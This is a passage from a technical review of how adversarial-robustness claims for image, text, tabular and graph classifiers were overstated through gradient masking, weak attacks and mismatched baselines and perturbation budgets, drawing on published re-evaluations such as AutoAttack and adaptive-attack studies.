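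In the same month as the refutation, two of the defence's creators reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. This adds little support, because that method also follows the gradient, and a saturated softmax can stall both attacks. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions a later version of distillation that addressed numerical instabilities, and says the defence can also be seen as gradient masking.

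### GAIRAT and the baseline's own curve

Defensive distillation raised the softmax temperature deliberately, whereas *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT, 2020) changes only how much each training image counts. During training, the method attacks every image with PGD and counts the steps before the network misclassifies it. Images that take few steps lie close to the decision boundary and get a larger weight in the loss, while those that take more get a smaller one. If every weight is 1, the method reduces to ordinary PGD adversarial training, which is therefore both the established baseline and GAIRAT with its claimed component removed.

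On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's published accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.76%, against 46.73% for PGD adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about a point lower, at 85.49% against 86.62%. A second attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps from each of five random starts and counts an image as broken if the network misclassifies it at any of the 200 steps. Accuracy under PGD+ was 0.65 points lower than under PGD-20 for the baseline and 3.44 points lower for GAIRAT. This was an early sign that PGD-20 had overestimated GAIRAT's robustness more than the baseline's.

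Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, because the published network's training data included extra images with automatically generated labels. They then repeated both attacks with the logits multiplied by α. All the attacks had a budget of 0.031.

| Attack | PGD adversarial training | GAIRAT | GAIRAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, α = 1 | 46.73% | 53.76% | +7.03 |
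| PGD+, α = 1 | 46.08% | 50.32% | +4.24 |
| PGD-20, α = 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% | −8.72 |
| PGD+, α = 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% | −6.69 |
| Lowest score for each network | 46.08% | 43.27% | −2.81 |

GAIRAT's fall is informative because the baseline did not fall with it. If α = 10 had lowered both networks' accuracy by ten points, GAIRAT would have kept its seven-point lead, and the right conclusion would have been that PGD-20 is a weak attack. Hitaj and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 and found that the baseline's accuracy was lowest at α = 1, the setting everyone already used, so the search revealed no overestimate in its published figure. The published PGD-20 figure for GAIRAT was too high by at least 9.87 points, which is more than the reported gain.

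Of GAIRAT's 8.72-point deficit under PGD-20 at α = 10, 5.88 points come only from weakening the attack on the baseline. A third network in the same tests shows more clearly the danger of using one α for all networks. It was trained with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial images that the network still gets wrong. Its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 46.79% at α = 1, about level with ordinary adversarial training, to 68.63% at α = 10, where it would have ranked first by 16 points. Under PGD+ at α = 10 it scored 69.30%, slightly more than under PGD-20, although PGD+ takes ten times as many steps, which suggests that the search works badly at this scale. A fair comparison therefore uses each network's lowest accuracy across the values of α.

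Hitaj and colleagues compare their result with Croce and Hein's network, in which most gradient components were zero. But Croce and Hein got their attack to work by dividing the logits, whereas GAIRAT was weakest when the logits were multiplied by ten. That suggests GAIRAT's logits are too small for PGD, which then pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once. GAIRAT's weighting of training images could plausibly cause this, since training does little to raise the network's confidence on images that barely count in the loss. Hitaj and colleagues did not publish measurements of GAIRAT's logits, so their small size remains an inference. It would explain why GAIRAT's score fell little when its creators ran PGD for 200 very small steps, since more steps do not help if each one divides its push among the wrong classes in the same poor way.

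GAIRAT has clearly lost its lead, but it is less certain that it is the worse defence. It trails by less than three points, and Hitaj and colleagues did not retrain the networks with several random seeds. They also did not run AutoAttack on the retrained network, and a stronger attack might lower both scores by different amounts. GAIRAT keeps more than 43% accuracy, which is unsurprising because it still trains on adversarial images.

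### False and possibly real gains in text classifiers

Raina and colleagues produced a false gain under TextFooler by lowering only a text classifier's temperature. The gain also appeared under the three other attacks they tried. Accuracy rose from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, which replaces words, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug. It rose only from 31.39% to 37.71% under BAE, which uses another language model to suggest replacement words. Agreement among several attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness if they all rely on the same probabilities.

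TextFooler and PWWS first rank a text's words by how much each affects the prediction. The average correlation between the rankings for the original and the overconfident model was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. Rounding is the likely cause, because with two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature could not change which word's removal lowers the probability most.

The same problem can arise by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted Danskin's Descent Direction, a 2023 method for adversarial training of image classifiers, for use on text. The method uses several adversarial examples at once to choose each weight update. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%, compared with 17.82% for ordinary training. The model's average confidence in its predictions on unaltered reviews was 99.97%.

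They traced this confidence to one detail of the method, which rescales every weight update to a fixed length. Ordinary training with that step added, and no adversarial training, reached 47.22% under TextFooler. When they limited only unusually long updates in the adversarial method, average confidence fell back to about 97%. The most useful control here is the baseline with this minor step added, because comparing the full method with ordinary training alone would have suggested that the gain came from the choice of direction, which contributed little.

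Recalibrating the Danskin model on unaltered texts before attacking it reduced its accuracy under TextFooler to 18.36%. Across the four attacks, recalibration removed 93% to 99% of the model's apparent gain over ordinary training.

Recalibration can fail without warning, as it did for the model with almost equal class probabilities. That model's average confidence was still 50.00004% after fitting, so the procedure had hardly calibrated it. An auditor can catch this by checking average confidence before and after fitting. Searching directly for the most damaging temperature is slower because the attack has to run again at each temperature.

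Transferred examples cannot replace recalibration either. The Danskin model kept between 48% and 53% accuracy on texts that Raina and colleagues produced by attacking the ordinary model, but only between 18% and 32% under direct attacks after recalibration. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used transferred examples successfully against defensive distillation, but those examples were built to fool the first network with high confidence.

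Raina and colleagues regard the gain from training at a high temperature as real because it survived recalibration. On film reviews, training at T = 200 raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 21.11% to 35.18%, and under PWWS from 21.36% to 31.49%. High temperature also helped when combined with PGD adversarial training, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 17.73% to 24.55%. Results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.71 points for the 35.18% figure.

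The gain does not hold for every dataset. On short messages labelled by emotion, training at T = 20 raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.77% to 6.42%. On news articles in four categories, the same temperature lowered accuracy from 29.46% to 23.50%, but when the model was trained on about a tenth of the articles, accuracy rose from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal to future work.

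They suggest that high-temperature training moves the logits of different classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more. That can't be the whole explanation, because if training makes every logit a hundred times larger, the same change to the input also moves the logits a hundred times further. Robustness increases only if the margin grows faster than the logits' sensitivity to the input. Large logits aren't evidence that this happens, but the recalibrated scores are evidence that it does on some datasets.

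### The 2025 claim for image classifiers

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report a much larger gain from the same idea in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ordinary image classifiers, without any adversarial images, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then attacked them with PGD-20 and an attack they call C&W, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives their results for a ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10.

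| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The baseline in these comparisons is the same network trained at temperature 1, without a defence. The main results include no adversarially trained network. Including one would have raised suspicion at once, because 94.29% is more than twice the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network under AutoAttack at the same budget.

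The C&W scores show that the PGD-20 scores are not reliable measures of robustness. Both attacks have the same budget, so true robust accuracy at training temperature 100 is at most 37.32%, and the PGD-20 score overstates it by at least 56.9 points. The C&W scores are not reliable either. On the undefended network, PGD-20 broke every image but C&W left 19.19% correctly classified, so this C&W attack fails the simplest control. The higher C&W scores at high temperatures could also come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

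Xuan and colleagues changed the temperature only in training. They generated adversarial images at temperature 1, which they argue keeps the attack's gradients from weakening. But defensively distilled models were also trained at a high temperature and attacked at temperature 1, where their softmax was saturated.

The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between temperatures 10 and 30 fits this explanation. If the true class leads by 5 in the scaled logits during training, the unscaled margin is 50 at temperature 10 and 150 at temperature 30. In single precision, the whole gradient vanishes at a margin of about 103, which lies between the two. Xuan and colleagues do not report the margins or the number format, so the calculation shows only that ordinary values could produce such a jump. They do publish examples in which PGD-20 hardly changes the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, as would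 happen if the search never left its starting point.

They argue instead that high-temperature training puts the wrong classes at nearly equal distances from an image, so an untargeted attack has no obvious class to aim for. They accept that the networks do not withstand targeted attacks, and they treat the DLR loss and the FAB attack as targeted because each aims at a single class. This rules out the two scale-invariant tests they discuss, and they report no results for either. They also say that both of their attacks use standard cross-entropy at temperature 1, although one of them, C&W, normally uses the margin loss. They report no black-box tests.

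The claim still fails if it is limited to untargeted attacks. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keep whichever one succeeds, so a network that targeted attacks defeat is not robust to untargeted attackers either.

No published reply appears to have tested these networks with other attacks. An auditor could start with a one-line change that divides the logits by the training temperature inside PGD's loss. If accuracy fell close to zero, the claimed gain came from the weakness of the original attack. Otherwise, the auditor could try the DLR loss and Square Attack next.

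Xuan and colleagues also report a smaller gain that is harder to dismiss. They trained a network on both clean and adversarial images and applied the temperature only to the loss on the clean ones. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% at temperature 1 to 49.16% at temperature 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The network trained at temperature 1 is a suitable baseline because it uses the same two-part loss. Xuan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report only PGD-20. The gain of 6.53 points is close to the 7.03 points that GAIRAT lost, and sweeping α for the networks trained at temperatures 1 and 70 would test it in the same way.

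## Defences whose gain shrank under stronger attacks

Rescaling the logits removes only one obstacle to an attack's search. The attack can also miss adversarial examples because it uses too few steps, the wrong step size, an unlucky starting point or an unsuitable loss, or because it does not account for part of the defence.

### How each part of an attack reduces slack

Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 defence with an attack that they strengthened in stages. The defence trains several networks together and rewards them for differing in their predictions for the incorrect classes. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a small budget of ε = 0.01, against PGD and similar attacks with ten steps of size ε/10.

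| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs on each image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of the different attack | 0% |

Step size made the largest difference, probably because the original steps were too small. PGD starts each pixel at a random point in its allowed range, which is 2ε wide, but ten steps of ε/10 cover only ε. If the most damaging value for a pixel is at one end of its range, about half of all random starts are too far away to reach it. Steps three times as large cover 3ε, which is always enough. The original results showed a sign of this problem, because a variant of the attack that starts from the unaltered image, exactly ten steps from either end of the range, tended to do better than PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found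 this odd and suspected that the attacks had not converged.

Large steps can overshoot, so no fixed step size suits the whole search. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven different step sizes on adversarially trained networks, and the runs tended to level off before reaching the highest loss. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. With the DLR loss, 43 networks kept an average accuracy of 50.47% under the best fixed-step version of PGD, about two points more than under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs.

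Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. If one run finds an adversarial example for a given image with probability q, then r independent runs all fail with probability

$$(1-q)^r$$

If a single run succeeds with probability q = 0.001, a hundred runs all fail about 90% of the time, and ten thousand all fail about 0.005% of the time. Restarts therefore matter little for a network on which most searches reach the same result, but a lot for one whose loss has many separate peaks.

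An attack's loss function must also match the attacker's goal. A 2020 defence called asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class a detector, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Its creators' attack first caused a misclassification, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. The highest-scoring detector might not belong to the predicted class, so the attack could use up its allowed perturbation on a score that the defence never checks. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class first and raised only that class's detector score, repeating the attack for every wrong class. With the defence set to reject 5% of clean images, this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

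An adapted attack has to include everything the defence does. ME-Net, which rebuilds each image from a random sample of its pixels, gives a different gradient for each sample. The main attack in its original evaluation used a single random draw at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws, which reduces the random error by a factor of about six, and the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%. Another defence gives each class a fixed point and assigns an image to the class whose point is nearest to the image's internal representation. Dividing the defence's unusually large logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but moving the representation directly towards each wrong class's point lowered it to under 0.5%.

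Gradient masking can distort a comparison even when both models face the same attack. Under 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a defence that Zhang and Xu published in 2020 kept 71.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the PGD-trained baseline of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.75%. An auditor who ran only this attack would have confirmed a gain of 26.65 points. The full AutoAttack lowered the baseline's accuracy only slightly, to 44.04%, but reduced the newer defence to 36.45%, 7.59 points below the baseline.

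### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, claimed a large gain on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a term to the usual training loss J that penalises differences between the logits for a clean image x and for its attacked copy x̃:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

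Here m is the number of images in a training batch, f gives the logits, D is an ℓ2 loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for ALP under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own baseline, a form of PGD adversarial training that uses half clean and half attacked images. The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, so they could move a pixel by no more than 20/255 in total. Each pixel's allowed range is up to 32/255 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end of the full range can't reach the other.

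They also tested two methods that need less computation because they use no attack during training. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing began as a control, to show how much the pairing penalty contributes without attacked images. To their surprise, it appeared highly robust on two datasets of digits, and they proposed it as a method in its own right. But nothing in this training obviously teaches a network to resist altered images, and an unexpectedly good score for such a control can also mean that the attack has failed.

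In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and released. Raising the number of attack steps in the supplied test code from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the attacked images to the attacker's chosen class. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinary network also falls to roughly zero at this perturbation budget, but in fewer steps, so ALP had slowed the attack without making the network robust.

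The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks, so the fall between them does not isolate the effect of the stronger attack. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published ALP results came from networks that had not been released. The released network had also learned to classify only from clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training.

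Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested that combination and both low-compute methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained most of the networks themselves and compared a default PGD attack with a much stronger one. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 76.5 on the 255-point pixel scale, the default attack used 40 steps of size 2.55, and the strongest used 200 steps of size 50 with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 16, the default used 10 steps of size 2, and the strongest used 400 steps of size 4 with 100 restarts. The table gives accuracy under the default attack, then under the strongest.

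| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Half attacked images | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
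| All attacked images | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| All attacked images, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had higher accuracy than both forms of adversarial training under the default attack but lower accuracy than both under the strongest. On MNIST, more and larger attack steps reduced its accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts reduced it to 5.0%. The same restarts reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 92.7% to 88.0%. Mosbach and colleagues also ran PGD 10,000 times on individual images and found that, for some, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example.

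When half the training images were attacked, full ALP still slightly outperformed adversarial training alone, by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When all of them were attacked, adding ALP lowered accuracy under attack by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and raised it by 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet. Whether ALP helps therefore depends on the baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, training only on attacked images without ALP reached 16.3%, compared with 13.5% for ALP with half the images attacked, though its clean accuracy was lower (41.2% against 45.2%). ALP's gain held up most clearly on CIFAR-10, where ALP with half the images attacked outperformed both forms of adversarial training.

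Even that gain is uncertain, because each score comes from only 1,000 images and one trained network. Sampling the images alone gives the CIFAR-10 scores a standard error of about one point. Mosbach and colleagues also could not tell whether ALP had made the networks more robust or had only distorted the loss enough to hinder their strongest attack.

### How many published claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The one exception had a reported accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%. The figures were close because the original evaluation was thorough, using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine networks that use randomness, and all nine scored lower than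 reported, seven by more than 10 points.

A lower score under a stronger attack doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, because the PGD-trained baseline also lost three points under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's results include 24 other CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budget of 8/255, and the reported robust accuracy of 16 of these was above the baseline's 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, nine of the 16 still beat the baseline and seven fell below it.

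Among the nine defences that stayed ahead of the baseline, no lead changed by more than about three points. Five of the leads grew, because the baseline lost more accuracy than the newer defence. The other seven defences had claimed leads of between 0.14 and 21.66 points, and ended between 0.56 and 17.11 points behind. This group included the two highest reported scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, which fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. Because leads in this sample either survived almost intact or disappeared, an auditor cannot correct a claimed lead by subtracting a typical amount from it.

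The three highest scores under AutoAttack, from 54.92% to 59.53%, came from adversarial training with additional data or pre-training. These defences still beat the baseline under this stronger attack, but their training recipe could account for much of the lead.

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of the thirteen defences they studied. Under these attacks, ten were little or no more robust than an undefended model. One of the ten, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so small changes to the image make the gradient jump unpredictably. With adversarial training, its reported accuracy was 50.0%. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image reduced this to 0.16%, which means that adding k-Winners Take All had made adversarial training ineffective instead of improving it. Another defence, which detects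 altered speech recordings, slightly increased the median change an attacker had to make, from 41 units to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

The other three defences kept some of their accuracy, and in each case a comparison shows how much the defence contributed.

- Mixup inference blends each image with several others and averages the logits. It had scored about 57% in its creators' adaptive evaluation, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. The new attack left 43.9%, so a gain of about 14.5 points shrank to 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues think that more steps or repeats would probably lower the score further.
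- ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. Without adversarial training it did have a small benefit. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random deletion of pixels and attacked only the trained network, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%.
- The second version of asymmetrical adversarial training, which predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, fell from 55% to 37%, less than ordinary PGD adversarial training achieves. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

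Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found a similar pattern outside image classification. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker can add or remove connections up to a set budget. For attacks on the whole test set, the budget was 5% of the connections if the attack came after training and 2.5% if it came before.

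"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorted 49 published defences by type and designed attacks for seven popular ones. All seven were less robust than reported. Most did little or no better than an undefended network, and some did worse. Comparison with the undefended network is especially important here because even the best attacks on whole graphs leave it fairly accurate, so a defence can score well without adding any robustness.

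SVD-GCN failed most dramatically. It replaces the graph with a simplified approximation before classifying its nodes. The approximation filters out most of the connections that standard attacks add, and the gradients through it are unstable. For the attack only, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a formula that gives more weight to changes that would survive the filtering. Accuracy fell to 24% when they changed the graph before training and to 9% when they changed it afterwards. A first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for an attack on a defence that removes connections between dissimilar nodes.

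### Where a fixed set of attacks fails

A good AutoAttack score is not enough to show that a defence is robust, although AutoAttack has exposed many false claims without being adapted to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack only partly defeated two defences that their own attacks broke completely. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

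In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier. They trained only the denoiser, on attacked images, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser left images almost unchanged, so the combination kept the classifier's accuracy. It also masked the gradients, even though it contained no operation known to do so. They then combined three such models and chose one at random for every prediction.

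Because the denoiser hardly changes an image, the attacker can ignore it. Boytsov and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and gave the resulting images to the full model. The table shows their results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, for classifiers already adversarially trained at a small or normal budget.

| Model with denoiser | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Attack that ignores the denoiser |
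|---|---|---|---|
| Single, classifier trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single, classifier trained at 8/255 | 84.8% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random choice of three, trained at 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random choice of three, trained at 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

One model scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10, almost 20 points above the best RobustBench result that Boytsov and colleagues list (71.1%), but its true robust accuracy is at most about 18%. With ordinarily trained classifiers, the best combination scored 74% under AutoAttack and at most 5% under an adaptive attack.

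RobustBench does not accept models that make random choices, and AutoAttack shows a warning when it detects one, though Boytsov and colleagues consider the warning easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack for such models contains only gradient attacks, so they added the gradient-free Square Attack. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a single ordinarily trained model with a denoiser to 1%, but left it at 74% when the model was chosen at random from three. The attack evaluates each change by the resulting scores, which in the random case also depend on which model is chosen.

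Randomness alone does not explain the failure. AutoAttack worked well on random combinations of three adversarially trained networks without denoisers. It overstated the accuracy of the single models in the table by at least 17 points even though they use no randomness, so a rule against random models would not have caught them.

Removing the denoiser would have been a misleading control because it would have made the denoiser appear effective. For a random choice of three ordinary networks, accuracy under a standard 50-step PGD attack was 2% without the denoisers and 89% with them, but an attack that bypassed the denoisers reduced the 89% to 3%.

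### How researchers chose the defences they re-tested

The failure rate in these surveys differs from the rate among all published defences, because people who look for weaknesses have reason to choose claims that seem too good to be true. For example, two teams re-tested logit pairing, which had been reported to raise accuracy about sevenfold, within a year of its publication. A reported gain of one percentage point is less likely to attract such attention, and a team that fails to break a defence has less to publish.

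The larger surveys reduce this problem in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and reported all the results. Some were obviously likely to fail, including one designed to destroy gradients and several with no adaptive evaluation. But they chose asymmetrical adversarial training because its creators seemed to have done everything right, and they at first expected it to survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues selected defences before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited one of each type. This avoids choosing defences because they look weak, though popular defences may differ from the rest.

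Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, and say that Tramèr and colleagues did too. In Croce and Hein's broader sample, variations of adversarial training were the most robust defences. The two surveys with hand-made attacks therefore omit the kind of defence most likely to remain robust, which probably makes the overall record look worse than it is.

Croce and Hein's sample has a different gap, because they could test only defences whose creators supplied a network or code. Several creators did not reply or had nothing to share. If researchers with weak results are less willing to share them, the true failure rate is higher than the survey's. An auditor who wants a failure rate should choose the sample by a rule set in advance, such as including every defence accepted at one conference in one year, and separately count the defences that cannot be tested.

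## How the perturbation budget can change the ranking

A comparison of two defences can mislead even when the attacks are perfect. Most papers report robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, and the defence that leads at that budget may trail at a smaller or larger one.

### The robustness curve

For each test image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. The robustness curve gives the robust accuracy at every budget:

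$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

Robust accuracy plotted against ε starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as ε grows. It should eventually reach zero, and checking that it does also tests the attack. A robust accuracy reported "at 8/255" is one point on this curve.

In an invented example, defence A has a clean accuracy of 90% and loses 5.5 points for every 1/255 of perturbation budget, while defence B starts at 80% and loses 3.75 points for the same increase.

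| Budget | Defence A | Defence B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | A, by 10 |
| 4/255 | 68% | 65% | A, by 3 |
| 8/255 | 46% | 50% | B, by 4 |
| 12/255 | 24% | 35% | B, by 11 |

The curves cross at about 5.7/255. A paper proposing A could test at 4/255 and report a three-point gain over B, while a paper proposing B could test at 8/255 and report a four-point gain over A. Both results would be correct, and a stronger attack would not change either.

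### Crossings in published results

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plotted these curves for eight CIFAR-10 models. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. PGD adversarial training also had higher clean accuracy (87.3% against 84.9%), so the two curves cross at least twice. The second crossing could not be seen from the usual summary figures, which favoured TRADES. At 8/255, under an iterative attack very similar to PGD, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%, and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation was also larger for TRADES (0.037 against 0.030).

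This reversal matters less than it may seem, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) notes that a budget of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 is enough to change an image's true class. Beyond that point, a changed prediction may be correct. Dong and colleagues also used the same number of attack steps at every budget, so some of the difference at 0.15 could come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

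The order of two models can also change with the number of attack iterations, but an auditor should interpret this differently from a change with ε. Extra iterations can only bring the measured robust accuracy closer to its true value, so the longer attack gives the better estimate. When the order changes with ε, both orders may be true, each at its own ε.

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a sharper reversal in models that classify rows of a table. One task is to recognise phishing web addresses from 63 features, such as the length of the address. By default, the attacker may change the features by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, and must respect the relationships between them (a hostname can't be longer than the whole address). At this budget, the accuracy of an architecture called TabNet was 91.8% with adversarial training alone and 89.9% with the best version that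 also trained on artificially generated rows (data augmentation). At a budget of 5, accuracy fell to 0% with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% with augmentation.

The model without augmentation leads at the default budget partly because it is biased towards predicting phishing. Simonetto and colleagues attack only phishing addresses, so a model that labels nearly everything phishing scores well. This model recognised 99.4% of unaltered phishing addresses, but its accuracy over both classes was only 70.0%. Since the two classes are equally common, it must have flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, compared with about 20% for the augmented model. The curve revealed this weakness, but clean accuracy on both classes would have done so too.

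### Training budgets

The budget used in training matters as well as the one used in testing. A larger training budget trains the network to give the same answer over a larger region around each training image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) points out that, for an image close to the decision boundary, this region soon includes images of another class. The network then cannot give a single answer across every region, and its clean accuracy falls. In *SORA*'s comparison of fast training methods, clean accuracy with one method, N-FGSM, fell from 87.40% at a training budget of 4/255 to 79.05% at 8/255 and 61.20% at 16/255.

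A baseline trained for a different budget from the new defence is therefore at a disadvantage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) compares its proposed defence, ARoW, with TRADES at several budgets, so its results can be used to estimate the size of this disadvantage. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at a test budget of 4/255.

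| Defence | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | 4/255 | 89.45% | 71.99% |
| TRADES | 4/255 | 88.30% | 71.29% |
| ARoW | 8/255 | 83.34% | 69.02% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.26% | 67.17% |

With both networks trained at 4/255, ARoW leads by 0.70 points. If an author trained ARoW at 4/255 and downloaded a TRADES network trained at the more common 8/255, the lead would be 4.82 points, nearly seven times as large. (The paper's caption gives a test budget of 8/255 for the networks trained at 4/255. That is almost certainly a slip, because networks trained at 8/255 kept only about 50% there.)

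Downloaded baselines can easily introduce this error, because well-known papers use different budgets. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* trained its CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and at 0.314 under ℓ2. Dong and colleagues tested at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and at 1.0 under ℓ2.

Some defences also train with a larger budget than their description suggests. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* gives each image its own budget, and the average settled at around 11/255, compared with 8/255 in ordinary adversarial training. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) recommends increasing each training image's budget until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum, because of a possible "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in accuracy when an attacker slightly exceeds the training budget. No single training budget makes PGD adversarial training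 an exact match for such methods, so an auditor can train the baseline at several budgets and check whether any of those networks equals the new defence in both clean and robust accuracy.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) proposes N-FGSM, whose training images differ from the originals by more than ε. As a control, the paper includes results for older methods trained with larger budgets, with every method tested at 8/255. GradAlign's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to 0% when its training budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. Taking clean accuracy into account, all the baselines did best when their training and test budgets matched.

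Matching the training budget to the test budget is a good default, but the best training budget can be smaller. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks at budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 was the most robust, averaged over three training runs. *Blind Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes from its experiments that a network is robust only at the budget it was trained for. The ARoW results contradict this, since training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 by only about three points.

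### Norms, pixel scales and rounding

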